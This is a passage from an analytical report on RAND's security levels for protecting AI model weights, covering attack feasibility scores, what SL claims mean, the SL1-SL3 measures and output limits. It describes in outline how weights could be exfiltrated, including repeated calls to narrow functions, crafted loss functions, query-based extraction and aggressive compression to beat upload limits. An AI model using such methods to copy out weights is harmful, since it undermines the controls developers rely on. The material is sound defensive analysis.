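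RAND doesn't explain "about a dozen", which may reflect a looser idea of feasibility. Eleven vectors, including wiretaps and access to zero-days at scale, score at most 2 at OC3 but at least 4 at OC5, so someone could fairly describe them as unlikely for criminals and likely for a determined state. The figure could also be left over from an earlier draft. RAND's text has at least one other small mismatch of this kind, since its conclusion refers to interviews with 31 experts and its methods chapter gives the number as 32. Nine is the relevant number for anyone applying the allocation rule.

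### How well the rule holds up

The most questionable part of the rule is that it treats an attack with up to a 20 per cent chance of success as infeasible. An attack that works one time in five is a serious threat if the loss would be permanent, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises with the number tried. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3, so the rule requires no defence against them at SL3. If an OC3 attacker could try all nine, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance, at least one would work 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁹). At 5 per cent each, the figure would still be 37 per cent.

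These numbers overstate the danger. No criminal gang would try all nine methods, which include a military takeover, and succeeding with one is only a step towards the weights. SL3 defences against other methods would also hinder the attack. But it is hard to say how large the overstatement is, because the lowest band runs from zero to 20 per cent, so an attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success gets the same score as one with a one-in-six chance. That difference is very important to a developer worried about catastrophic misuse of its model. RAND warns that vulnerability to a single vector can in most cases compromise an organisation's security.

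The rule is also circular at the bottom of the scale. It places defences against the ten vectors available to amateurs in SL1, but the experts scored those vectors against a company that already had SL1 protections. They still gave an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making progress through social engineering. The OC1 scores therefore describe what amateurs can still do once SL1 protections are in place. The scores for the other levels don't show how attackers would fare against the matching defences, because even an OC4 operation was scored against a company at SL1.

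Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly filled this gap for algorithmic know-how. They asked experts how strong the defences were as well as how feasible the attacks were, and calculated "gap scores" from the difference. This helped them find security levels that were too weak or too strong for the attackers they were meant to stop.

The rule determines when a defence first appears, not how strong it should be. Social engineering is a threat from OC1, but a defence that stops an amateur's mass mailing may fail against an intelligence service that has studied one employee for months. The higher levels therefore need stronger measures against the same vectors.

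RAND also departed from the rule in places. Less secure copies of the weights score 2 for amateurs, so a defence should appear in SL1, but RAND first requires regulating and monitoring copies in SL2. Encryption of weights in transit appears in SL2, earlier than the rule implies, since eavesdropping scores 1 until OC3. Such exceptions are easy to justify. Encrypting traffic is cheap, for instance, and RAND considered how measures work together as well as which vector each one counters. Because of these exceptions, nobody could reconstruct the five lists of protections from the scores alone.

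### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking, which covers the first four of the nine categories. Their answers varied widely on supply-chain attacks, physical access, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks, which are methods that academics seldom study or that only a few attackers use. RAND describes side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale as especially contentious, though zero-day access belongs to one of the conventional categories.

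Most experts agreed that nobody knew much about AI-specific attacks. They rated model extraction anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. Part of the question is whether a thief could do anything useful with only some of the weights.

The experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The allocation rule therefore bases SL4's additions on the least certain scores. Of the eight vectors that first score above 1 at OC4, six belong to categories where the answers varied widely, and a seventh is model extraction. The eighth, deliberate backdoors, is the only one from a category on which the experts largely agreed. The case for defending against phishing at SL1 is therefore much stronger than the case for leaving side-channel attacks until SL4.

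Some of the disagreement probably comes from what experts have seen in their careers. In the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as shielding against side-channel attacks, were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that others don't, or they may be used to organisations that accept almost any cost for secrecy, but the study doesn't show which.

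In the 2024 study, experts increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and in the 2026 study they overwhelmingly ranked insiders and human intelligence operations among the main risks to algorithmic know-how.

### Why the scores may be too low for states

RAND thinks its scores may underestimate attackers, and most of its reasons concern states. Public evidence covers only the attacks that someone has detected and disclosed. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND could list a method based on testimony about secret cases, but only if several experts knew of the method and were free to mention it.

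States may also have methods that no outside expert has thought of. RAND's appendix gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers that became public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the US National Security Agency already knew about it. A list of attack methods drawn up in 1980 by experts relying on public knowledge would have omitted it. Individual software flaws can also stay secret for years. An earlier RAND study, cited in the appendix, found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outsider detecting it.

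The scoring exercise, however, assumes the target is an average technology company. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack, so its actual odds may be better than the table implies. This advantage is probably largest against methods that ordinary security teams understand and smallest against those that only states use.

### Which scores were likely to change

RAND marked seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific methods. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lends some support to RAND's concern about AI systems. They added the leakage of secrets through coding assistants, which may have broad access to a company's code and reveal parts of it to staff who aren't authorised to see them.

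The 2026 experts also rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible even for amateurs. In the 2024 table, tampering with code that a developer adds to its own scores 1 for OC1, and RAND did not mark that score as likely to change fast. The difference may reflect a real change in two years, but the 2026 experts used a different rating method and judged a different asset, which is easier to steal in small pieces.

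Of RAND's omissions, leaving the discovery of individual zero-days unmarked now looks the most dated. RAND scored it 1 for amateurs two years before AI agents began breaking into simulated company networks where nobody had planted a way in. If a new panel raised that score to 2, the allocation rule would move the first defences against zero-days from SL2 to SL1. The level definitions would stay the same, but a developer that met the 2024 list for SL1 would lack some of the defences the rule requires.

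## What a security level claims

The feasibility scores describe what attackers can do to an average company. A security level describes a goal for the defender, which is a system that can probably stop operations of the matching operational capacity. RAND's five definitions differ in the degree of confidence, the share of operations covered and the attackers included.

| Level | Confidence | Share of operations | Attackers |
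|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | Not qualified | Amateur attempts (OC1) |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart" | "most" | Professional opportunistic efforts, either untargeted or of moderate effort (OC2) |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | Not qualified | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart" | "most" | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) |
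| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" | "most" | The most capable states' top-priority operations (OC5) |

### Reading the wording

RAND gives no number for "likely" or "most", and each could mean little more than half. Under that reading, a developer that is 51 per cent confident of stopping 51 per cent of OC4 operations meets the SL4 definition, but this alone justifies expecting to stop only about 26 per cent of them (0.51 × 0.51). If both words mean 90 per cent, the figure is 81 per cent. Few people would publicly defend the loose reading, but two developers could claim SL4 in good faith and mean quite different things by it.

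The word "most" is missing from SL1 and SL3, so read literally, SL3 covers criminal gangs more completely than SL4 covers the routine work of intelligence agencies. RAND doesn't comment on the difference, which is probably a drafting accident. The "or" in SL3 means "and", because RAND's list of measures for that level combines protections against gangs with protections against the developer's own employees.

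Unlike the lower levels, SL5 is defined by what someone could plausibly claim a system can do, and a plausible claim can be false. The definition is probably this cautious because experts disagree about whether anyone can stop the most capable states. The most optimistic think a developer with the SL3 measures already has SL5 protection, while the most pessimistic think nobody will ever reach SL5. RAND is less careful when it introduces the levels. It describes SL5 there as a system "protected from top-priority operations", without "most" or "plausibly", so a reader who sees only that description could take SL5 for a guarantee.

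"Thwart" is also open to interpretation. One way to measure it is by how long a theft would take. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats the step from SL3 to SL4 as lengthening a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. This fits RAND's categories, in which an OC4 operation has a year and an OC5 operation has several. A covert transfer that needs two years would defeat the OC4 operation but perhaps not the OC5 one. Time is a poor measure against thieves who don't mind being noticed, since they may be able to carry the disks out of the building.

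### The goal and the list of measures

A security level is defined by which attackers fail to get the weights. For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark system, which is a list of concrete protections covering what the developer has installed and which rules its staff follow.

RAND describes each benchmark as the estimated minimum for meeting the level's goal, and elsewhere as a system that "roughly" achieves it. Neither description is strict, so a developer that lacks an item may still meet the goal, and one that has every item may still be vulnerable to the attackers that level is meant to stop.

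A small laboratory could keep an unreleased model on a few machines in a guarded room, with no network connection. Such a laboratory might stop nearly every OC2 hacker without running a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws and is on the SL2 list. RAND allows for this by distinguishing organisations that fall consistently short of a benchmark from those that achieve similar goals "in a slightly different way".

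Completing a level's list without meeting its goal is more dangerous than the reverse. The SL3 list requires staff to use the weights only through software that makes copying hard. A developer could write such software and meet that requirement, but leave a programming error that lets an intruder read the whole file. A developer can also complete a list and later stop meeting the goal because attackers get better tools, such as AI agents.

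A developer that says "We are at SL3" could mean at least three things. It may have implemented every measure listed for SL1 to SL3, which an auditor can check. Its security team may believe that the system would probably stop OC3 attackers, whatever measures it uses. Or an outside red team may have attacked the system and failed.

A red team's failure is the most direct evidence of the outcome, but a convincing test would be very expensive. Suppose "likely" means that at least 80 per cent of attacks fail. Fourteen failures in a row would be good evidence for the claim, because if the true failure rate were 80 per cent or lower, 14 independent attacks would all fail less than 5 per cent of the time (0.8^14 is about 0.044). If each attack used the full budget of its category, the tests would cost up to $14 million for SL3, $140 million for SL4 and $14 billion for SL5. The tests would still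 omit some attacks, because a private red team could not lawfully tap a telephone network or threaten an engineer's family.

In practice, testers mount a few smaller attacks and reason from the results. The lists of security measures matter because a developer can show that it has a measure in place far more easily than it can show that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal the weights. RAND's wording for SL5 seems sensible for the same reason, since an argument that such an attack would fail may be all that anyone can offer.

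*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, in which "security level N" means controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N". A footnote explains that this refers to RAND's goals and principles rather than its benchmarks. The evaluation calls the qualifier vague. Committing to goals is defensible because it lets the company replace a measure that doesn't suit its systems or that attackers have learned to get round. But if an outsider found that Google DeepMind lacked half of RAND's SL2 measures, that would not show that the company had broken its policy.

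A claim also needs to specify which copies of the weights it covers. RAND considered five settings:

- training
- research on trained models
- the developer's own internal use
- public access through an API
- customers' premises, where another organisation runs the model.

If a developer protects its training cluster to SL4 but lets a customer run the same model in an ordinary server room, a thief would target the customer. A claim such as "We are at SL3" is informative only if it applies to every place that holds the weights, or if the developer names the exceptions.

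### The promise covers one operation

All five definitions describe how well a system withstands attack operations, not whether the weights will still be safe after a year. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance for several levels of defence.

| Share of operations the system stops | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
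|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A system that stops 60 per cent of OC4 operations stops "most" of them and could meet the wording of SL4, yet ten attempts would almost certainly produce at least one theft. Even if the system stopped 90 per cent, ten attempts would more likely than not produce a theft. A single theft is enough to defeat the system's purpose, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

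The number of attempts a developer should expect is unclear. The leading states spread their OC4 operations over targets around the world, so a leading AI developer might face only a few a year. But several states may want the same model, and the attempts add up for as long as the model is worth stealing.

The 65 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 10 per cent is instead the chance that the system has a flaw every OC4 team would find, and that without such a flaw they would all fail. Ten attempts would then have the same 10 per cent chance of success as one. If attackers learn nothing from failure, the risk in real cases probably lies between 10 and 65 per cent. If they do learn, later attempts are more likely to succeed and the risk could exceed 65 per cent, though defenders also learn from the attempts they notice.

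The same arithmetic applies across companies. If five developers hold models of similar ability and each has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the one operation aimed at it, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5). Google DeepMind seems to have had a similar concern. In the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it recommends level 4 for models that reach a threshold for automating machine-learning research, but stresses that the whole frontier AI field must adopt that level.

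### Why a gap doesn't average out

Suppose a thief can attack over the network with a 2 per cent chance of success or bribe a technician with a 60 per cent chance. Halving the network risk lowers the average of the two from 31 to 30.5 per cent, but a thief who chooses the better route still has a 60 per cent chance.

According to RAND, its nine categories of attack can often be independent paths to the weights, so spending more to stop unauthorised code does not make up for a gap in physical security or in defences against human intelligence. One forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence.

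If OC3 attackers have one good route to the weights, the system is not at SL3, however well the developer has closed the others. A percentage score is therefore not very informative. A developer with 95 per cent of the SL3 measures may lack only a visitor log, or it may have no control over copies of the weights. A developer also cannot make up for missing SL3 measures by adding a few from SL4.

Protections can compensate for each other when an attacker must pass all of them on the same route. If two independent layers each let through 30 per cent of attackers, 9 per cent get past both. The result is the same if a strong layer lets through 10 per cent and a weak one lets through 90 per cent. An assessor therefore has to know whether the attacker can go round a strong measure before giving credit for it.

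Partial progress can still be valuable. A developer with excellent network security and a poorly guarded office is well protected against a gang that works only from abroad. Its official level might be SL2, a single number that understates its protection against that gang but accurately reflects its weaker protection against everyone else.

RAND generally advises developers to get one level's controls working well before spending on the next, since cost and effort rise steeply. It makes an exception for developers that must move up several levels within a few years, because they may need to start the slowest measures early. Such a developer could rebuild part of a data centre for SL4 before finishing SL2. A developer that says it is "working towards SL4" could therefore have almost any level of protection today.

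### Which model needs which level

RAND's five levels rank degrees of protection for model weights, but RAND does not assign models to them. In its words, the levels don't "in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". RAND lists some considerations for choosing a model's level, including what the model can do and whether its capabilities could threaten national security or competitiveness.

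A developer could therefore truthfully claim a security level and still have inadequate security, because how much it needs depends on the model. SL2 could be more than enough for a model if anyone can download an equally capable one, while SL4 could be too little for a model that a foreign government would spend $1 billion to obtain. Developers judge how much security their models need in their frontier safety policies.

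### Fixed levels or self-chosen goals

RAND went against the trend in general security guidance because the public may be harmed if a developer sets its own security requirements too low. Three older frameworks show the alternatives. The Cybersecurity Framework, from the US standards agency NIST (2024), applies to any organisation. ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power grids. FIPS 140-3 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and guards the keys.

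| Framework | Levels | What a higher level means | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | SL1 to SL5 | The system can probably stop more capable operations | RAND names no one |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Four Tiers | The organisation manages risk more rigorously | The organisation itself |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | SL1 to SL4 | Protection against more capable and motivated attackers | Certification bodies, for products and some processes |
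| FIPS 140-3 | Four levels | The module meets stricter requirements | Accredited laboratories and the US and Canadian governments |

The NIST framework is the most flexible. It lists desirable security outcomes, which NIST says are "not a checklist of actions to perform". An organisation describes the outcomes it achieves now in a Current Profile and the outcomes it wants in a Target Profile. Its leaders also choose a Tier. In an example from one of NIST's guides, they choose Tier 2, "Risk Informed", for identifying and protecting against risks.

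Two AI developers could both reach their Target Profiles even though one planned for phishing emails and the other for a foreign intelligence service. NIST also provides for Community Profiles, which are shared baselines that a sector or another group with common interests can publish. The framework doesn't set a fixed bar for securing model weights, but AI developers could set one by writing a Community Profile.

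ISA/IEC 62443 is much closer to RAND's approach and uses the same labels. According to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from the industry alliance ISAGCA, SL1 covers casual or accidental violations, and SL4 covers highly motivated attackers with sophisticated means, extended resources and specialist skills. The series has no SL5, so SL4 is its highest level but the second highest on RAND's scale. A power company engineer who hears that an AI developer is "at SL3" could easily mistake that for an industrial rating.

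The industrial standards also make a distinction that would help with RAND's levels. ISAGCA separates the level an owner wants (the target), the level a product can provide if properly set up (the capability) and the level a working system reaches (the achieved level). An AI developer's "SL4" could mean any of these. For example, a chip might be capable of supporting SL4 while the data centre around it achieves SL2.

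The other distinction is between areas of security. IEC, the international body that helps develop the series, explains that a level is, strictly speaking, a list of seven numbers, one for each basic requirement. Part of a plant might have the levels (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), where the fourth number, 1, means that its owner cares little about keeping data secret. For model weights, confidentiality would need one of the highest numbers. A list shows differences between areas that a single level hides, but it is harder to use in a public promise.

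IEC also allows "compensating countermeasures" when, for example, old equipment cannot support a requirement. This is compatible with RAND's rejection of a similar trade-off if the substitute counters the same threat. A guard may be able to replace an electronic lock, but better antivirus software cannot.

A FIPS 140-3 level means that a product has passed specified tests. NIST describes the levels as "increasing" and "qualitative". Its *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) explains that accredited laboratories test a module against requirements in 11 areas, and the US and Canadian authorities review the reports and issue certificates. The US government treats encryption without this validation as providing no protection. Such testing is possible partly because a cryptographic module has a clear boundary. A RAND level depends on an organisation's machines,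 buildings, suppliers and staff, which can't be sent to a laboratory for testing.

RAND concedes that an organisation can follow an overly flexible framework and remain insecure, while an overly prescriptive one can lead it to focus on a predefined list instead of its own weaknesses. RAND places its benchmarks nearer the prescriptive end. Separating the goal from the list reduces the danger of being too prescriptive, because a security team can depart from the list to meet the goal. But the developer will usually decide whether its substitute is good enough, which brings back some of the problem with flexibility. A company that finds network isolation too costly, for example, could adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

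### The disclaimer and its limits

RAND states that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It intends them to inform security teams' decisions, not override them. In the summary, RAND says that the levels also "are not meant to be used as a standard".

One objection is that people will use a numbered scale as a standard anyway. A regulator or customer can write "SL3" into a rule or contract much more easily than "a level of security that informed experts consider sufficient". Someone then has to check compliance, and it is far easier to check whether a developer has completed the list of security measures than whether its weights are secure. The developer then has a reason to complete the list as cheaply as possible, even where the same money would do more to fix its actual weaknesses.

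Parts of RAND's report encourage using the levels as a standard. From SL2 upwards, each benchmark begins by requiring all the controls from the levels below. RAND says the framework lets organisations "concretely assess whether they roughly meet the threshold" of a level, and it offers the levels as a rough blueprint for companies' safety policies. By 2026, Thiergart and colleagues had put "SL5 Standard" in the title of their draft.

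The disclaimer is still good advice about how to read the lists, and RAND had a practical reason for it, since a standard needs someone to maintain it. The ISA/IEC standards have a five-year update cycle, and NIST's manual for FIPS 140-3 went through four revisions between February 2024 and May 2025. RAND expected its benchmarks to need corrections but did not set up a body or timetable for making them. The only revision it records, in June 2024, added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and extended the appendix on attack methods. A contract that requires "RAND SL3" without a date or a named assessor may therefore commit a developer to a list from 2024.

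## The benchmark systems for SL1, SL2 and SL3

A developer would have to put just over a hundred measures in place to complete RAND's list for SL3. The overview tables contain 26 for SL1 and 40 more each for SL2 and SL3, although some of the later entries are stricter versions of earlier ones. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the total for all five levels was 167.

RAND groups the measures by subject. One group covers the weights, including their storage, physical protection and monitoring. Others cover the model's resistance to malicious queries, the rest of the company's network, and its staff, security testing and security team. The groups stay much the same from level to level, so a reader can see how the measures for one subject, such as software updates, change at higher levels.

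RAND gives each level a single list of measures, which has to cover five quite different environments. During training, many chips constantly read and change the weights. Researchers want to run unusual code on finished models. Members of the public, and most employees who use a model internally, need only its answers. A customer that runs the model on its own premises has a complete copy in a building the developer does not control. The developer therefore has to work out what each measure means in each environment.

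### The climb in figures

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for updating staff devices | Two weeks | 7 days | 2 days for critical security updates |
| Deadline for updating production systems | Up to a month | 21 days | 7 days for critical security updates |
| Security team | May be one person | A qualified team on call at all hours | At least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more |
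| Where the weights may be | Mostly in a commercial cloud | Only on servers | A few central locations, on machines with no less secure uses |
| Who may read them directly | Relevant groups of employees | Up to the whole relevant development team | Up to 50 people, on an isolated network |
| Outside testing | None required | Review by an accredited firm | Attacks by an elite team that has the system's code and employee credentials |

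RAND gives several of these figures only as examples. Under SL3's staffing rule, a company with up to 480 employees needs 24 security staff, and one with 3,000 needs 150.

The update deadlines are probably the most outdated part of the benchmarks. They date from 2024, and AI agents can now break into simulated company networks without human help. Leaving a known flaw unpatched for two weeks, as SL1 allows, is likely to be more dangerous now than when the experts accepted that interval.

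### SL1: ordinary commercial security

A developer can reach SL1 mostly by buying well-known products and turning on their built-in protections. Staff have their own accounts, passwords of a minimum length and a second login step, usually a text message or an authentication app. Computers run antivirus software and lock after perhaps a minute of inactivity. The developer encrypts the weights, logs which accounts open them, and checks its systems for flaws at least once a year.

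RAND advises companies at this stage against building their own security tools, because they are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones. Keeping the weights with a large cloud provider also provides guards and locked doors that a young company would struggle to arrange.

At SL1, the developer trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company equipment, and nothing stops a researcher from keeping a copy of the weights on a laptop. RAND considers SL1 insufficient for reliable security "against all but the most trivial attackers".

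### SL2: good practice without gaps

SL2 mostly requires standard good practice, applied everywhere, because an opportunistic attacker needs only one opening that the developer overlooked. For example, a company might require a second login step for email but forget about an old file server.

Any action involving the weights now requires a physical security key as the second login step, because a key is much harder to steal by trickery than a code sent by text. Staff use the key for every such action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. The security team sends employees fake phishing messages to find out who needs more training.

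The most important change for the weights is that they must stay on servers with built-in access control and encryption. This keeps them off laptops, which people carry through airports, use to open email and sometimes lose. Keeping the weights in known places also makes many other controls possible, since a developer can't monitor a copy it doesn't know about.

RAND is not quite consistent about centralizing copies of the weights at SL2. In its commentary, it calls gathering all the copies onto a limited number of monitored systems a critical part of the level. In its detailed list, it still allows untracked copies on the internal network, as long as the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or searches for them regularly. Employees lose the ability to make extra copies only at SL3.

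SL2's threat model excludes insiders, and its measures would do little to stop them. The whole development team may have access to the weights. The developer records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit, so an employee who copied the weights would probably leave evidence, but that evidence would not undo the theft.

The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, and many thought that organisations had already adopted a good number of the measures. However, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that AI companies were interested in storing the weights centrally and controlling who could use them, but had not yet done so comprehensively. He called this "a very basic thing".

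### SL3: assuming the attacker is already inside

At SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that an attacker has access or abilities they did not expect. The attacker may be an employee, know of a zero-day vulnerability, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. Fixing flaws one at a time is not enough against such an attacker. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The developer should therefore leave as little as possible for the attacker to try to exploit.

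Suppose a criminal gang has taken control of a researcher's laptop through a malicious email. At SL1 the weights may be on the laptop, and the gang only has to upload them. At SL2 they are on a server, so the gang has to wait until the researcher logs in with the security key, then use that session to read the file. At SL3 neither the researcher nor the gang can read the file from the laptop. The gang would also have to find a flaw in the narrow program through which the researcher uses the model, and even that should not be enough, because SL3 requires two independent security layers.

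Many of the other measures replace trust in people with checks. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no way for anyone to bypass this rule. Software enforces security policies wherever possible, so that they don't depend on staff remembering instructions. RAND illustrates the need for this with the millions of emails meant for US military addresses (ending in .mil) that people mistakenly sent to addresses in Mali (ending in .ml).

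Employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, and all staff learn how to report suspicious behaviour. Such reports might catch a fair share of thieves. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data from their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

SL3 is hard to reconcile with customers running a model on their own premises. Its access rules forbid any third-party service from having access to the weights, and such a customer is a third party with a full copy. RAND may have meant this rule to cover only the outside tools that a developer uses. Even if so, the customer's building, staff and suppliers would also have to meet SL3, and few customers would accept that for one product. The Mistral leak, in which a customer's employee released the weights, is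 the kind of failure these controls would need to prevent.

The experts agreed less about SL3 than about SL1 and SL2, but they mostly differed over details. Some thought the whole level should be slightly more or less demanding, and some wanted to add or remove a few measures. The SL3 list includes honeypots even though many experts believed they don't work.

### Permitted interfaces

The biggest change for researchers at SL3 is that they must use a permitted interface in their ordinary work instead of reading the weights directly. RAND suggests three kinds of interface and lets security teams reject some or add others, but every route to every copy of the weights must have at least one approved constraint.

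*Certified functions* are the most restrictive kind. The security team approves only operations that would be hard to abuse to extract the weights. Public access through an API already works this way. For researchers who want to train a model further, RAND suggests two functions. One accepts inputs in numerical form and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients, which measure how a small change in each of those results would affect the training error, and returns the matching gradients for the inputs. Only trusted researchers would get these functions, which return long lists of numbers instead of a few words.

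Reviewers have to consider what a function could do if someone called it many times. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight, chosen by its position in the file. One weight is useless on its own, but a user could request every position in turn and copy the whole file. A one-terabyte file with two bytes per weight holds 500 billion weights. At a million calls a second, a short program would copy them all in under six days.

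A function that runs the model with any loss function the user chooses is also unsafe. A loss function normally measures the model's error, but a user could write one whose output reveals part of the weights. Certification therefore depends on how well the reviewers understand such attacks. Even an interface meant only for answering queries can leak weights, as the partial extraction of OpenAI models' weights showed.

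*Output-limited access* gives researchers more freedom by letting them run any code on a secure server that holds the weights, but the server returns data only slowly. The limit covers every kind of output because an employee could otherwise disguise the weights by running a calculation on them, as Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris.

An *isolated network* is for work that needs unrestricted access. Researchers work in a secured room on computers with no outside connections, and nobody may bring storage devices in or out. They can still leave with whatever they remember or write down, but that is very little. At 3,000 characters a page, 100 gigabytes would fill more than 30 million pages. The search at the door is the weak point, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND expects that it will become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device, and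 notes that isolated rooms are costly and hard to scale.

Developers sometimes need to make a full copy of the weights, for example when they open a new data centre. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy.

### What an output limit achieves

Output limits can protect model weights by making them slow to copy. RAND gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year (400 × 24 × 365 kilobytes). At that rate, copying one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights would take about 285 years.

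A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many models also use a *mixture of experts*, in which only some parts of the network handle any one input, so a quarter of the parts might be enough for a dangerous use. Together, these savings would leave a sixteenth of the file, or about 63 gigabytes. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the file, and preferably less. For the one-terabyte model, a tenth is 100 gigabytes, which the server would still take more than 28 years to release.

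RAND also describes a much looser arrangement that gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and sets a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50.

| | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a year | 12 GB | 600 GB |
| Time to copy the full 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months |
| Time to copy a useful 100 GB | 8 years 4 months | 2 months |

One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to steal the weights, by which time the model would probably be far less valuable and the researcher might well have been caught. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who broke into the system that manages their accounts might control all 50 accounts and would then need only two months.

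The quota also conflicts with RAND's suggestion that total output should stay below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes a year for all users combined, a sixtieth of what 50 accounts could release. Staying within it would leave each researcher only about 17 megabytes a month. The server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour meets the limit if the developer calculates it from the size of the full file, but not if the developer uses only the useful tenth. At that rate, a researcher would need 104 days to draw one month's quota, so the two examples must describe different systems.

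RAND also writes that researchers "cannot read more than about 100 bits per second", which refers to people's reading speed. "Bits" is probably not a slip for "bytes", even though RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second. Nevo used the same figure for reading speed with Rodriguez and Harris, and it is roughly right. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits of plain text per second, and considerably fewer if the text is compressed. Nevo also gave 100 bits per second as an example of a limit, which would allow 45 kilobytes an hour, about a ninth of what RAND's limit allows.

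### The dispute over output limits

RAND reports a heated debate about output limits. Some experts thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

The harm done by output limits depends partly on engineering. Nevo gave the example of a researcher who wants to chart a statistic about the weights. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a 100-kilobyte image of the chart would use up 15 minutes of output. The 50 numbers behind it might take up only a few hundred bytes, and the researcher's own computer could draw the chart. Someone who needs to examine millions of numbers at a time has no such easy solution.

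Whether the limits work depends on how far a thief can compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to do extra work to repair the model afterwards could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. In their model of an attack, this cut the time needed from months to days. The evidence is weaker for the higher ratios. Their capability tests covered only two small models, and the larger one, which was repaired less, lost noticeably more of its ability. For bigger models, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not what the repaired models could do.

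Compressing the one-terabyte file 16 times would leave 63 gigabytes, roughly in line with RAND's advice to assume a tenth of the original size or less. Compressing it 100 times would leave 10 gigabytes. Fifty accounts with a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte each could release that in six days, and one account could do it in ten months. The server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour would still need almost three years. The compression results are therefore a strong argument against generous quotas, but not against output limits in general. Brown and colleagues themselves list strict upload limits among the most effective defences.

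Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) argued in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a developer could set much tighter limits if it compressed the text it sent to users. In one method, the sender and receiver have the same language model, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the model's predictions. With models adapted to the subject, this reduced text to about a tenth of its original size without changing a word. When a model rewrote its answers more briefly before they were compressed, the result was around 3 per cent of the original size.

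They also tested a more extreme method, in which a strong model answers ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker model, which then writes the reply. On easier tests, the weaker model solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that previously only the strong model had solved. It did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from questioning itself. On harder tests the range was 7 to 38 per cent, so users would notice the difference.

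Rinberg and colleagues' argument relies on weights being generally harder to compress than text. Brown and colleagues' work makes this less certain, since shrinking weights 16 to 100 times is at least comparable to shrinking text 10 to 30 times. A developer would also have to compress every answer it sends, while a thief would compress the weights only once.

The compression of users' text matters more above SL3 than at SL3, because SL3 limits output only on the interface for researchers' own code, and limits on every connection begin at SL4. For public access at SL3, RAND relies on monitoring and on a cap on how fast each set of credentials can use the model. It estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, extracting all the weights would probably take months. This estimate is very cautious for plain text from one account, which would receive under 7 gigabytes a year at about 17 bits per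 token, the figure that Rinberg and colleagues use. An attacker with thousands of accounts could receive far more, so the monitoring has to add up unusual activity across all users.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, which let it block suspicious traffic. It said that introducing them had forced it to understand how data flowed out of its systems, which had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It expected to lower the limits "over time" until an undetected theft became very difficult. Its experience shows that a large developer can serve customers with some output limit in place, but does not yet show that it can do so with a tight one.

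### How many people should have access

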